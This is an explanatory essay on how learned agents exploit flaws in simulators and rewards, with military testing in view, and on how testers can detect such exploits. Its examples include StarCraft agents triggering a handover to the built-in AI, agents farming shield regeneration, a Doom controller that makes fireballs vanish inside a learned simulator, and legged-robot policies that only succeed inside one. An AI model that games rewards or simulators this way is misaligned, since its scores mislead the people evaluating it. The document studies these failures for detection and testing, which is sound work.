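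The reward curve could not reveal the difference. Samvelyan and colleagues offer a version of the reward that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the team wins a fraction p of its battles, its average reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

This formula doesn't depend on who commanded the units. Suppose an untrained team wins 5% of its battles, for an average reward of −0.9. Once its units learn to leave, the built-in AI is fighting itself. If the armies are identical and neither has a better position, each side should win about half the time, raising the average reward to about 0. A researcher would see a long, steady improvement, as if the agents had learned to fight moderately well.

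A separate evaluation would not have revealed the problem either, because the benchmark's main measure is also the share of battles won. The researchers had to watch the battles to find the problem.

They removed the advantage of leaving by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. A penalty for leaving, like the one in hide-and-seek, would have kept the handover in place.

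Dharna and colleagues say they would have classified the case as a flaw in the reward if the team had chosen a penalty as the remedy. That seems a poor way to classify it, since the choice of remedy doesn't change the cause. The reward correctly favoured winning, and the error was in the software that let another program do the fighting.

The built-in software can also help agents during a battle. In StarCraft II, an idle unit normally fires back without orders when attacked, so an agent could earn credit for fighting while doing nothing. Samvelyan and colleagues prevented this by replacing the friendly units with passive copies, and the Army laboratory changed its Blue units similarly. Neither change would stop the game from taking over at a boundary, because a separate mechanism does that.

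The same problem could arise in a military test, because many defence simulators include scripted behaviour for their forces. If a learned opponent's units return to a script when they leave an area or lose their connection, the opponent may learn to trigger the switch. The resulting battle could be entirely realistic, unlike one in which tanks cross a wadi, and the system being tested might have a real weakness if it lost. But if it won, it would have beaten only the script, while its testers believed that it had withstood an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

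### Farming the enemy's shields

Agents in the same benchmark also exploited shield regeneration, an ordinary rule of the game. Units of the Protoss, one of StarCraft II's alien races, have shields that absorb damage before their health falls and that regenerate if the units aren't attacked for a while. SMAC's designers had rewarded agents for removing either shield or health points. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped killing Protoss units when they had the chance, and instead let the shields recover, depleted them again and repeated the cycle.

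*SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight version of the benchmark, explains how SMAC scales this reward. The software divides the damage by the enemy's total health and shields plus any bonuses, then multiplies by 20, so a team that destroys everything once should earn 20 points. Suppose the total is 1,000, of which shields make up 300. Each time the agents strip all the shields, they earn

20 × 300 / 1,000 = 6 points.

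Four rounds bring in 24 points, more than a clean victory, even if time then runs out and the battle counts as a defeat.

As with the boat race in CoastRunners, the flaw was in the reward, which counted damage to the enemy without subtracting what the enemy recovered. In the handover, the reward measured the right thing, but the surrounding software was at fault. Rewarding only victory would have ended the shield farming, but the agents learned to leave the battle under that kind of reward.

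The two exploits also affect the scores differently. *SMAClite* notes that regeneration can push a team's total above 20, which should make a researcher suspicious, but a victory by the built-in AI earns the same +1 as any other victory.

Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the shield exploit, but *UneVEn* (2020), a study of cooperative learning, describes a related problem in the benchmark's default reward. The software calculates how many health and shield points the enemy lost in each step. This number is negative if shields regenerate faster than the agents remove them, but the code drops the minus sign to keep rewards positive. An enemy that loses 10 shield points and later regains them therefore produces 20 points of reward before scaling, instead of the correct total of zero.

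*UneVEn* suggests that the default reward may harm learning, because agents can earn reward while the enemy recovers. Using two standard learning algorithms, the study compared the default with versions that count the enemy's recovery against the agents. The choice made little difference on most maps, but on some the agents performed better with the penalty.

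## When the simulator is itself a neural network

The designers of the StarCraft II benchmark could stop their agents from leaving the battle by rewriting the hand-written boundary rule. Learned simulators contain no such rules. They are neural networks that engineers train to imitate a game or a physical process, and Dharna and colleagues contrast them with hand-written physics engines. Agents can exploit both, but a learned simulator's errors lie in different places and are harder to look for.

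### How a learned simulator works

Engineers start with recordings of states, actions and the states that followed. They then adjust the network f to make its average error on those recordings as small as possible:

average of ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖²,

where s_t is the state at step t and a_t the action. To simulate a fight or a walk, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input. A small error at one step therefore changes everything that follows.

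A hand-written flight model applies the same equations everywhere. Its drag figure may be wrong at an altitude where nobody has tested the aircraft, but drag will still slow the aircraft down. A neural network is trained only to match recorded data, so outside that data it can predict that a missile speeds up in a turn. A reviewer also cannot find the mistake by reading the code. Anyone who read the AlphaDogfight damage formula could see that the gun never missed, but a network would encode the equivalent rule across thousands or millions of numbers.

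In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a video simulator on 200 control tasks and arcade games and found its errors concentrated in situations that its training recordings rarely covered. Such a network may make errors that look convincing on screen, such as redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data, or making the ball in Pong jump back into play after a point.

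Air-combat researchers already use learned models, including some listed by Dantas and colleagues that estimate the engagement zones of air-to-air and surface-to-air missiles. The usual older method, as Dantas and colleagues explain in the PoKER paper, is to compute a table of missile flights in advance and interpolate between the entries. An engineer can see which launches a table covers, whereas a learned model returns a plausible number for any input, including launches unlike any in its training data.

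### Fireballs that never formed

The best-known exploit of a learned simulator comes from *World Models* (2018), in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller for a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the player has to dodge them. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counted as solving the task.

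One network learned to compress each frame from 10,000 recorded games of random play into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The controller then practised only inside the second network. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the controller's 1,088 weights, so this was not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but the controller was still optimised for a high score.

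In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Movement has no such effect in the real game. The simulator network had learned which frames tend to follow which, and certain movements led it to predict frames without fireballs.

Along with the compressed frame, the controller also received the predicting network's hidden state, the running memory from which the network computed each prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber shared it because doing so had raised the average score in a car-racing task from 632 to 906, but they compare it to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. Besides seeing a fireball forming, as a player can, the controller could read the numbers that determined whether it would keep forming, and its movements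 changed those numbers. An opponent with perfect state information knows where a missile is, but this kind of access could help it find actions that make the missile vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber report no Doom controller trained without the hidden state, so nobody can say how much of the exploit depended on it.

The researchers responded by adding randomness. The network predicted several possible next frames with a probability for each, and a setting called temperature controlled how randomly the program chose among them. At a low temperature, the monsters never shot fireballs, whatever the controller did. Raising the temperature made them shoot again and made the predictions harder for the controller to steer.

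| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random movement scores about 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with almost perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller solved the task comfortably.

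The added randomness did not make the network more accurate. It still got the number of monsters wrong, and at high temperatures the player sometimes died for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed the real game to find the best temperature, because the simulated score was highest at 0.10, which gave the worst of the five controllers in the real game.

Simulators built from recordings can leak information in other ways. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a steering network that engineers tested in a simulator, which warped recorded road images to match the car's position. The warping left distortions that revealed the human driver's path, and the network learned to follow them. The engineers became suspicious when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes. On real roads, without the distortions, such a network drives poorly.

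### The ANYmal audit

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found a similar failure in the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands, 50 times per simulated second. A second network predicts when the robot falls.

The public training data contain 200 seconds of walking in 10,000 rows, and the robot never falls in them. Singh rebuilt the simulator from these data and checked it on recordings left out of training. In one test, its forecasts over seven seconds were 2.8 times better than a forecast that nothing changes.

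Singh then trained policies inside three rebuilt simulators and tested them in a separate physics model. They fell in all 80 episodes, whereas the developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80. Inside the learned simulators, the same policies had fallen in at most one of 512 episodes (0.2%) and earned rewards of 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the simulator that the developers had released. That policy fell in 10% of its episodes in the physics model, although later policies trained the same way fell in about a third. As in Doom, the policies that scored higher in the learned simulators did worse when tested outside them.

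An obvious cause is that the second network's training data contained no falls. Even when given the true history leading up to a real fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. But the released simulator also missed all eight such falls by its own policy, so the missing data can't be the whole explanation.

Distance from the training data separates the two more clearly. During simulated walking, the failed policies' states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from that data as those of the developers' policy. The ratio was 1.9 for the policy trained in the released simulator. The failed policies earned their rewards in situations where the simulators' predictions were close to guesses.

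### Why accuracy on recordings did not help

The recordings that Singh held back contained the same competent trot as the training data, so they could only test how well a simulator predicted good walking. They could not test its predictions for a robot that leans too far or kicks with the wrong leg, as a policy constantly does during training.

More varied data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million new steps, including some from failed policies and random motion. One simulator trained on them was more accurate than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead, though less accurate at 368. Yet the developers' policy fell in 39% of episodes inside it and in none inside the released simulator. Singh blames two design mistakes for part of this, so more data might still help.

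In a more controlled test, Singh trained 18 copies of the released simulator a little further on the new physics data. All 18 became more accurate at 1 and 8 steps, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Singh doesn't know why. Running the developers' policy inside each copy predicted the outcome better than short-range accuracy did, but a team building its first opponent may have no trusted policy to run. The study covers only one robot with one gait, in a physics model that Singh built, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

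A common safeguard is to train several predictors and subtract their disagreement from the reward, which should keep a policy close to the training data. In the released simulator, disagreement was generally higher where errors were larger, but it was much too small. At 100 steps, a range that should have contained 68% of outcomes contained 4.6%. In the simulator trained on 6 million steps, the penalty outweighed the reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode after a single step.

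*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust small prediction errors. It proves that a simulator which does not rank all policies exactly as reality does will rank some pair in reverse, even among nearly optimal policies. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions and a continuous range of policies. How large a reversal can be depends on how far ahead the rewards count. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, rewards count over roughly H steps, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ. Solved for the size of the reversal, the paper's bound is

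ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1)).

If one policy scores more than ε points higher than another in the simulator, it cannot score more than ε points lower in reality. With an error of 1%, ε is about 0.8 points out of a possible 10 over a horizon of 10 steps, and about 50 out of 100 over 100 steps. At 100 steps, in the worst case, a policy that scores much higher than another in the simulator could score much lower in reality.

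Short prediction horizons seem to help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one task, and suggests that short predictions and replanning at every step were the reason. Each new plan started from the real state of the task, a correction that an opponent trained entirely inside a learned simulator doesn't get.

### Training the simulator against a policy

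In May 2026, Dann and colleagues proposed to train the simulator as one side of a game. The other side is a policy that looks for the largest gap between simulated and real reward. With J_sim and J_real as before, the objective is

min over simulators, max over policies π, of |J_real(π) − J_sim(π)|.

Searching every policy is impractical, so one method adds a critic, a network that learns to tell real next states from simulated ones. The simulator learns to reduce the difference the critic finds. Another policy earns reward for reaching situations where the difference is large, and the real transitions it collects become training data for the next round.

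For continuous states such as positions and speeds, the main guarantee is

largest gap ≤ γ × L × κ × (e_model + e_critic).

Here e_model is the error the critic still detects on the data, and e_critic allows for an imperfect critic. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. L limits how sharply expected future reward can change between neighbouring states, which is a demanding assumption in combat. If a missile kills its target at 9.9 metres but does nothing at 10.1, L is large and the guarantee is weak.

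The coverage factor κ matters most. No policy of interest may visit any situation more than κ times as often as that situation appears in the data. If an opponent spends 10% of its time in a steep dive that makes up 0.1% of the data, κ is at least 100. If the data contain no such dives, no finite κ exists, and Dann and colleagues say the guarantee is then void.

In the first comparison, on five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, but the average error rose on one task. The comparison favours the new method because it could collect fresh data from difficult regions, while the standard simulator had only the original, biased data.

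The second comparison is fairer. Both methods collected a million steps from the real task, and new policies then trained only in the resulting simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible real reward on all four tasks, while those from the standard method, which collected data by pursuing ordinary reward, failed on three. The "real" tasks were physics simulations, so the results show that the method can copy one simulator into another, but not whether it works on a physical machine.

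### When nobody can observe the real opponent

A team could collect a million steps from its own aircraft in about 28 hours of flight, at ten decisions a second. Hansen and Wang needed far less data. They adapted their video simulator to new tasks with as few as 50 real runs, which they chose by looking for likely errors. But both methods require trying an action in the real system and recording what happens.

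Testers cannot do this with an enemy's aircraft or missiles, so they cannot measure J_real for a learned opponent. Any available recordings show only what the enemy did while being observed. A test should explore tactics missing from those recordings, and κ has no limit for those tactics. The Doom remedy also fails without access to the real system, because choosing the right temperature required the real game.

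*COMBAT* (2026) trains a network to reproduce an opponent that the player does not control, but the network needs recordings of play against that opponent. If an air force uses recordings of its own pilots acting as the enemy instead, the network will learn how those pilots fly, which may not be how the enemy flies.

Testers can still apply the new method to their own aircraft. They can let a policy search for manoeuvres where the simulator mispredicts the aircraft's behaviour, fly those manoeuvres, and add the results to the training data. For the enemy's weapons, a hand-written model is usually better. It may be no more accurate than a network, but its assumptions about range, drag and turning limits are explicit numbers that an analyst can dispute. For example, if an opponent wins only when an enemy missile keeps its speed beyond 60 kilometres, the testers know which number to question.

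## Detecting exploits

Testers usually judge an opponent by its win rate, but they cannot tell from that whether it relies on an exploit. Suppose two opponents each beat the system under test in 80 of 100 fights, one by flanking it and the other by triggering a collision error. Their win rates are the same, and running more fights in the same simulator would not separate them. A sudden jump in reward is also at most a hint of an exploit, since OpenAI's seekers gained reward from learning to use ramps, a legitimate skill, as well as from learning to surf. To find an exploit, testers have to examine what happened during the fights.

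### Watching the fights

The simplest method is to have experts watch recordings. At Lockheed, Pope and colleagues had experts, including a former pilot, judge the dogfighting policies from "a few playbacks", then adjusted the rewards in response. An expert can notice behavior that nobody has written a rule for, such as an aircraft flying straight through debris.

But testers who watch only a few recordings can miss an exploit. If an opponent uses it in one fight out of ten, a tester who watches five random fights has a 59% chance of missing it (0.9 to the fifth power). The tester would have to watch 29 fights to bring that chance below 5%. Testers can improve their chances of seeing the exploit by picking fights that the opponent won unusually fast or from a bad position.

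Exploits can also be hard to spot on video. A contact error can last a single physics step of 4 milliseconds, while video at 30 frames a second has one frame every 33 milliseconds. The viewer sees a can fly out of a basket but not the error that threw it. Other exploits look ordinary at any playback speed. A tank on forbidden ground moves like any other tank, which may be partly why Goecks and colleagues at the Army laboratory discovered their tank exploit so late.

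*Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 32 software developers about physics errors. Of the developers, 84% relied on visual inspection at least sometimes, and 88% said the errors are hard to see with the naked eye. About two thirds had two years' experience or less, so specialists might do better.

The same study tested whether AI models could detect physics errors by watching video. Its dataset, PhysiXFails, contains 1,000 game clips, half of them with a physics error. In one, a person makes a kayak move forward by running inside it, much the same error that let OpenAI's seekers surf on boxes. The best detector, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 311 of the 500 faulty clips and wrongly flagged about 119 normal ones. On the related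 task of naming the physical rule a clip breaks, Gemini scored 89.5% with a prompt that let it work out the rules for itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better, but a model that only watches video still has no more information than a human viewer.

### Physical limits and conservation laws

A program can check every step of every fight. The simplest checks enforce limits, such as a top speed for each vehicle or a list of terrain it may not enter. A terrain check would have flagged the Army laboratory's tanks at their first illegal crossing. Other checks use conservation laws. For example, when two objects collide and no other force acts on them, their total momentum should be the same before and after.

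Setting the limits is hard because fast motion is often legitimate. On a robot benchmark called RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues tried flagging every episode in which an object moved faster than 1 metre per second. The rule flagged 43% of episodes, but only about one in ten of those contained a real error. Limits also miss any exploit that stays within them. For example, a speed limit would not detect a gun that never misses.

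### SimuGuard's three filters

Zhou and colleagues traced the flying can with SimuGuard, a tool they introduced in October 2026 that checks more selectively. They built it for simulated robots that handle household objects, but the same steps could also apply to vehicles.

After every physics step, SimuGuard records each object's position and velocity, every contact the engine reports, and the commands sent to the robot. On the RoboTwin benchmark, this adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time per step. The failed episodes that were replayed averaged about 25,000 steps, so recording one adds three to five minutes. That delay is acceptable in a test but not over the millions of fights in a training run, so testers would probably record only the finished opponent and a few earlier versions.

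The first filter flags objects that suddenly start moving on contact. The object must have touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, be moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step, an acceleration of about 9 g. Within 240 milliseconds it must also travel at least 4 centimetres, and either fly free for 16 milliseconds or stay in violent contact with its container.

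The second filter removes motion that gravity explains. An object that falls a height Δz from rest reaches a speed of

v = √(2gΔz),

and SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times this value. An object that has dropped 20 centimetres could have reached about 2 metres per second, so it has to exceed 3 to count. On a task where the robot drops bottles into a bin, the first filter flagged 20 drops and the gravity filter removed them all. On 60 episodes that people had labelled, it raised SimuGuard's agreement with them from 39 episodes to 58.

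The third filter removes events in which the robot moves the flagged object indirectly, by moving another object. For example, when the robot pushes a basket, the bread inside normally moves too. SimuGuard finds every object that touched both the robot and the flagged object in the previous 40 milliseconds, and drops the event if the flagged object's peak speed is less than 1.5 times that of the fastest of them.

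All three filters easily catch the can. No part of the robot was touching it when its speed jumped to 22 metres per second, and it would have had to fall about 25 metres to reach that speed. The filters would probably miss box surfing, because a steady push moves the box without any sudden jump.

### Tracing the false overlap

Testers can use a flag to find the step to examine. Across 99 ejections on the can-and-basket task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket, although the can had moved less than 1 millimetre in that step. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces involved were actually a median of 15 millimetres apart. Removing a 21.5-millimetre overlap within 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, fairly close to the measured velocity change of 4.4 metres per second.

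The cause was a single constant in the collision code. PhysX 5.3.1 measures the distance between two objects using small triangles, and the constant sets the size below which it treats a triangle as having no area. Even a right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres is below this threshold. Triangles from a thin basket wall are often too small, and the code then returns a wrong distance. When the team recomputed 20 false contacts with the smaller threshold from the next version of PhysX, all 20 disappeared, while 4 real contacts kept their depth. In new runs with the corrected constant, the robot-control model LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, up from 89, with no ejections.

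### Why exact replay is hard

Testers replay a recorded episode by running it again with the same actions. The replay has to be exact, because an inexact one could itself change the outcome.

Pope and colleagues, on Lockheed's dogfight team, gave identical inputs to identical networks on two types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about one part in a million. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, so the differences compounded, sometimes enough to change who won. If such a difference grew by 1% per step, it would be a million times larger after about 1,400 steps, or 28 seconds into a fight that could last 300 seconds.

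The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently. It retrained all its policies with state values truncated to six decimal places and actions to two, so that most tiny differences vanished before they reached the aircraft's controls. Some mismatches remain, and truncation makes them larger. If one processor computes an action as 0.4999999 and the other as 0.5000001, the truncated values are 0.49 and 0.50, so the difference grows from 0.0000002 to 0.01. If action values are evenly spread, two that differ by one millionth will truncate to different numbers about once in 10,000 times. With four controls set 50 times a second, that is about once every 50 seconds.

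SimuGuard avoids the problem by not running the policy again. It rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded commands from the first step. Even so, Zhou and colleagues had to deal with three complications:

- PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once objects are touching, and the motion drifts by millimetres to centimetres. A replay therefore has to start from the beginning of the episode.
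- Other software changes the simulation between physics steps, and SimuGuard has to record these changes too. On the LIBERO benchmark, one of them affects the physics solver's initial guess. With that guess recorded, all 400 replays were exact; without it, none of the 33 tried were.
- The scoring can depend on values outside the physics. RoboTwin checks how far the robot was told to open its gripper, and when the replay didn't restore that value, only 7 of 12 bowl-stacking outcomes matched.

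With these details handled, 96 failed episodes, 2.4 million steps in all, replayed bit for bit. So did 25 episodes on a different machine.

### Reruns with one setting changed

A rerun is a replay in which testers change one simulator setting to see whether the outcome depends on it. Zhou and colleagues made each change 0.1 seconds before the first ejection, so everything before the change stayed identical. The table shows LingBot-VA's 21 failures with an ejection on the can-and-basket task. The speeds also include 16 successes with an ejection.

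| Change | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Engine separates objects at no more than 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations per step | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

Each of the three changes turned more than half of the failures into successes, so a different outcome is not enough to identify the cause. The speeds are more informative, because they show that only the speed limit stopped the violent throw. With more solver iterations, the engine still threw the can, but the can often ended up in a place that counted as success.

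The timing of the speed limit also matters. When the team applied it from the first step, it also turned both failures without an ejection into successes, because it altered ordinary contacts throughout the episode. A narrower version limited only the ejected object, and only for 0.3 seconds. Across five tasks, this version turned 21 of 40 failures with an ejection into successes and 10 of 19 successes into failures. It changed none of the 133 comparison episodes without an ejection, which is good evidence that the ejections had decided the outcomes that changed.

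Rerunning a fight is also limited because both sides' recorded actions were responses to the original events. If the rerun removes an impossible burst of speed, the system under test will still dodge an attacker that is no longer there. The rerun therefore shows whether the recorded actions depended on the error, but not whether the opponent could have won in another way.

Testers can let both policies react to the changed physics, but then chance again affects the results. Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take over one second before the ejection in each of the 21 failures. It succeeded in 15 with a cap on the can's speed, but also in 10 with the physics unchanged. A tester who had run only the capped version would have credited the cap with all 15 successes.

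### How many flags are real

Five robotics engineers rated 60 clips from the can-and-basket task without knowing where each came from. They judged 37 of the 40 clips that SimuGuard had flagged to be physically implausible, a precision of 92.5%. They judged none of the 20 comparison clips to be implausible.

Precision was much lower on RoboLab and another benchmark, RoboDojo. One member of the team reviewed 400 episodes and found that only 26% and 30% of the flags, respectively, marked real errors. Many false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack that slid on a table. On RoboDojo, keeping only the flags with deep contacts raised precision to 65% but discarded 29% of the real errors. Filters that work in one simulator therefore need to be checked again in another.

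SimuGuard still saves a lot of work. It flagged 764 of RoboLab's 4,800 episodes. About 200 of those flags were probably correct, and they covered an estimated 84% of all the errors. A plain speed limit that flagged the same number of episodes caught 65%. A speed limit tuned on the reviewed episodes scored slightly better than SimuGuard on a combined measure of precision and coverage, but Zhou and colleagues scored it on the same labels, which gave it an advantage.

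None of this is evidence that the robots had learned to exploit PhysX. On the five tasks where ejections were common, they occurred in 91% of LingBot-VA's failures but only 9% of its successes, so they mostly hurt its performance. Ejections also occurred in the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning. If an opponent has learned an exploit, the artifact should be concentrated in its wins and become more common as training goes on. Testers can measure both from the same logs.

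### Fuzzing the physics engine

Before training any opponent, testers can also look for errors by fuzzing the simulator, which means feeding it many automatically generated inputs and checking the results. In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) fuzzed four physics engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Stanford's Nimble, and Taichi.

A fuzzer must recognise wrong answers without knowing the right ones. PhyFu uses the fact that, without friction or chaos, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state under the same forces. It slightly changes a starting state and simulates both versions. It then tries to make the two final states match by adjusting the change with the engine's gradients, which describe how the final state responds to small changes at the start. The simulated motion is wrong if the final states match while the starting states still differ, and the gradients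 are wrong if the final states never match.

PhyFu tried 10,000 inputs in each of eight settings, and 5,932 of the 80,000 produced errors. Of these, 341 had no obvious fault and may be false alarms. More than half of the errors involved gradients that pointed in the wrong direction. These would not help a learned opponent, since ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use the simulator's gradients, but other errors could. For example, when several objects collided at once in Nimble, the engine applied each push twice and doubled the total momentum. An agent rewarded for throwing things could learn to arrange such collisions.

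The fuzzer's assumptions exclude much of a battlefield, including tanks, which depend on friction with the ground. Air resistance causes a similar problem, because it slows a fast object more than a slow one and brings different starting states closer together. Fuzzing the physics also cannot find a missing rule or a gun rated as more effective than it really is, because neither breaks a law of motion.

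Xiao and colleagues considered detecting bugs by comparing two engines on the same scene, but found this problematic. Engines use different models of materials and different numerical methods, so their results can differ even when neither has a bug.

### Learning agents as fault finders

The same search that leads learned opponents to exploit errors also makes them useful for finding those errors, and game companies already use them this way. According to *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023), testing the 601 features of *Battlefield V* by hand would take about half a million hours, or 300 work-years. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues reported that learning agents found exploits and bugs in several types of game.

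An ordinary agent is of limited use for detecting exploits, because it settles on one and stops looking for others. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) measured this at Electronic Arts by training agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Twenty separate training runs produced only two ways of scoring, one in nine runs and the other in eleven.

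The team then trained agents one after another. An agent got no reward for a goal if an earlier agent had scored with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same spot. In ten rounds, the agents found the original two strategies and eight more. Ten rounds took 14 hours on a single computer, and thirty took 48. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours.

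These were weaknesses in the goalie's software, not in the physics. In a military test, the goalie would be the system under test, and testers would want to find strategies like these six. But the same method could also find simulator errors, and it would stop one exploit from hiding other ways to win. For a dogfight, testers might count wins as similar if the winning shots had similar ranges and angles. An opponent that got no reward for head-on shots would have to find another way to win.

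The definition of similarity needs care. Some hockey agents learned to score without shooting, which surprised Fuchs and colleagues and at first caused a bug in their setup. People still have to decide which strategies are faults.

### An energy check for an air-combat log

An aircraft's energy is a good quantity to monitor, because speed and height are valuable in a dogfight and an aircraft cannot gain both for free. For an aircraft of mass m, speed v and height h, the energy is

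E = ½mv² + mgh.

In still air, only thrust and drag can change this total. Lift acts at right angles to the direction of flight, so it turns the aircraft without adding energy. Over a short stretch of the log,

unexplained energy = change in E − sum of (T cos α − D) × v × Δt,

where T is thrust, D is drag, α is the angle between the thrust and the direction of flight, and Δt is the time between log entries. The result should be close to zero.

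For example, a 12,000-kilogram fighter has 100 kilonewtons of thrust along its path and 60 kilonewtons of drag. It starts at 200 metres per second and climbs 55 metres over the next two seconds. The table shows the check for three possible final speeds, assuming the speed changes steadily.

| Final speed | Energy gained | Work by thrust minus drag | Unexplained | Work by thrust alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
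| 204 m/s | 16.2 MJ | 16.2 MJ | 0.0 MJ | 40.4 MJ |
| 213 m/s | 38.7 MJ | 16.5 MJ | 22.2 MJ | 41.3 MJ |
| 215 m/s | 43.8 MJ | 16.6 MJ | 27.2 MJ | 41.5 MJ |

The first case is normal, and the other two are physically impossible with this thrust and drag. The last column is useful when the log does not include drag. Pope and colleagues name position, velocity, thrust and fuel load among the values that their simulator supplied, but not drag. In still air, drag can only remove energy, so an aircraft can never gain more energy than its thrust provides. This weaker test catches the third case but not the second, so testers should get the drag from the flight model if they can.

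Small discrepancies are normal, because the log samples a continuous motion. Testers can run the check on scripted flights first, then flag anything well above the largest discrepancy in those flights. They should also add up the unexplained energy over longer periods. A leak of half a megajoule per second is only 0.01 megajoules in a fiftieth of a second, which rounding could hide, but over a minute it adds up to about 255 metres of altitude. Over periods that long, testers also have to allow for the weight of the fuel burned.

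Turns need a separate check from the energy check because they leave the aircraft's energy unchanged. At 200 metres per second, a 9 g turn changes the aircraft's direction by about 25 degrees per second. A simulated aircraft could turn at 40 degrees per second and still pass the energy check.

Neither check tests whether the flight model is right. If the simulator's drag is 20% too low, the log will still balance, because the motion and the check use the same wrong figure. Only flight data can reveal that error. The energy check would also have passed Falco's head-on attacks on Banger if the aircraft flew correctly, because it does not use the gun's damage formula.

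## Telling an exploit from a real tactical discovery

Even if a behaviour passes every physical check, as Falco's head-on attack might, testers still have to decide whether it is an exploit or a tactic that a real enemy could use. They can't tell by asking whether it surprised experts or the designers. Two older cases, a move in a board game and an electronic circuit, show why.

### A move that looked like a mistake

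In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind, who was in Seoul for the match, saying that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the operator had made an error. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that professional commentators also thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in the right place for AlphaGo to win.

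Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, which measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. It gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match.

AlphaGo's Move 37 shows that experts' surprise is weak evidence against a tactic, but it gives no reason to believe that a strange tactic found in a combat simulator would work in reality. AlphaGo practised the same game it played in Seoul, with the same complete rules, so Move 37 could not have exploited a simulation error. A strange tactic in a combat simulator may work only in the simulator.

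### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a steady repeating signal, without the capacitors that normally set its timing. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best of many candidate designs, searched for ways to connect ten transistors. It tested every design on real hardware, so there was no simulator to exploit.

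Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target of 25,000 cycles per second. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating steadily, by using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The score rewarded any strong output, even noise, and the radio signals were steady enough to score well during each 2-millisecond measurement.

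Nobody had planned for radio reception, but it was real physics, and the flaw was in the score. The trick also worked only with computers nearby. A learned opponent might similarly discover that a ridge reflects radar in a useful way. If testers dismissed this as cheating because nobody had thought of it, they could miss a weakness that an enemy might also find, at least near that ridge.

### A procedure for testers

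The two cases suggest that asking whether the behaviour is strange is less useful than asking whether the opponent would still win if the simulator were right about whatever the win depends on. Testers can work through the second question in this order, from the easiest checks to the hardest, and stop when the answer is clear.

1. Name the simulator feature on which the win seems to depend, in terms that someone could measure, such as "every shot inside a 1-degree cone does damage".
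2. Correct the feature. If nobody knows the right value, vary it across the plausible range.
3. Run the frozen policy, which is the trained opponent with no further learning, in the changed simulator.
4. Train the opponent again in the changed simulator and repeat the test.
5. Compare the quantities that decided the fight with real data, such as firing trials or flight logs.
6. Run the policy in a second simulator that models the feature independently.
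7. Fly or drive the decisive part of the behaviour with real vehicles, if that is safe.

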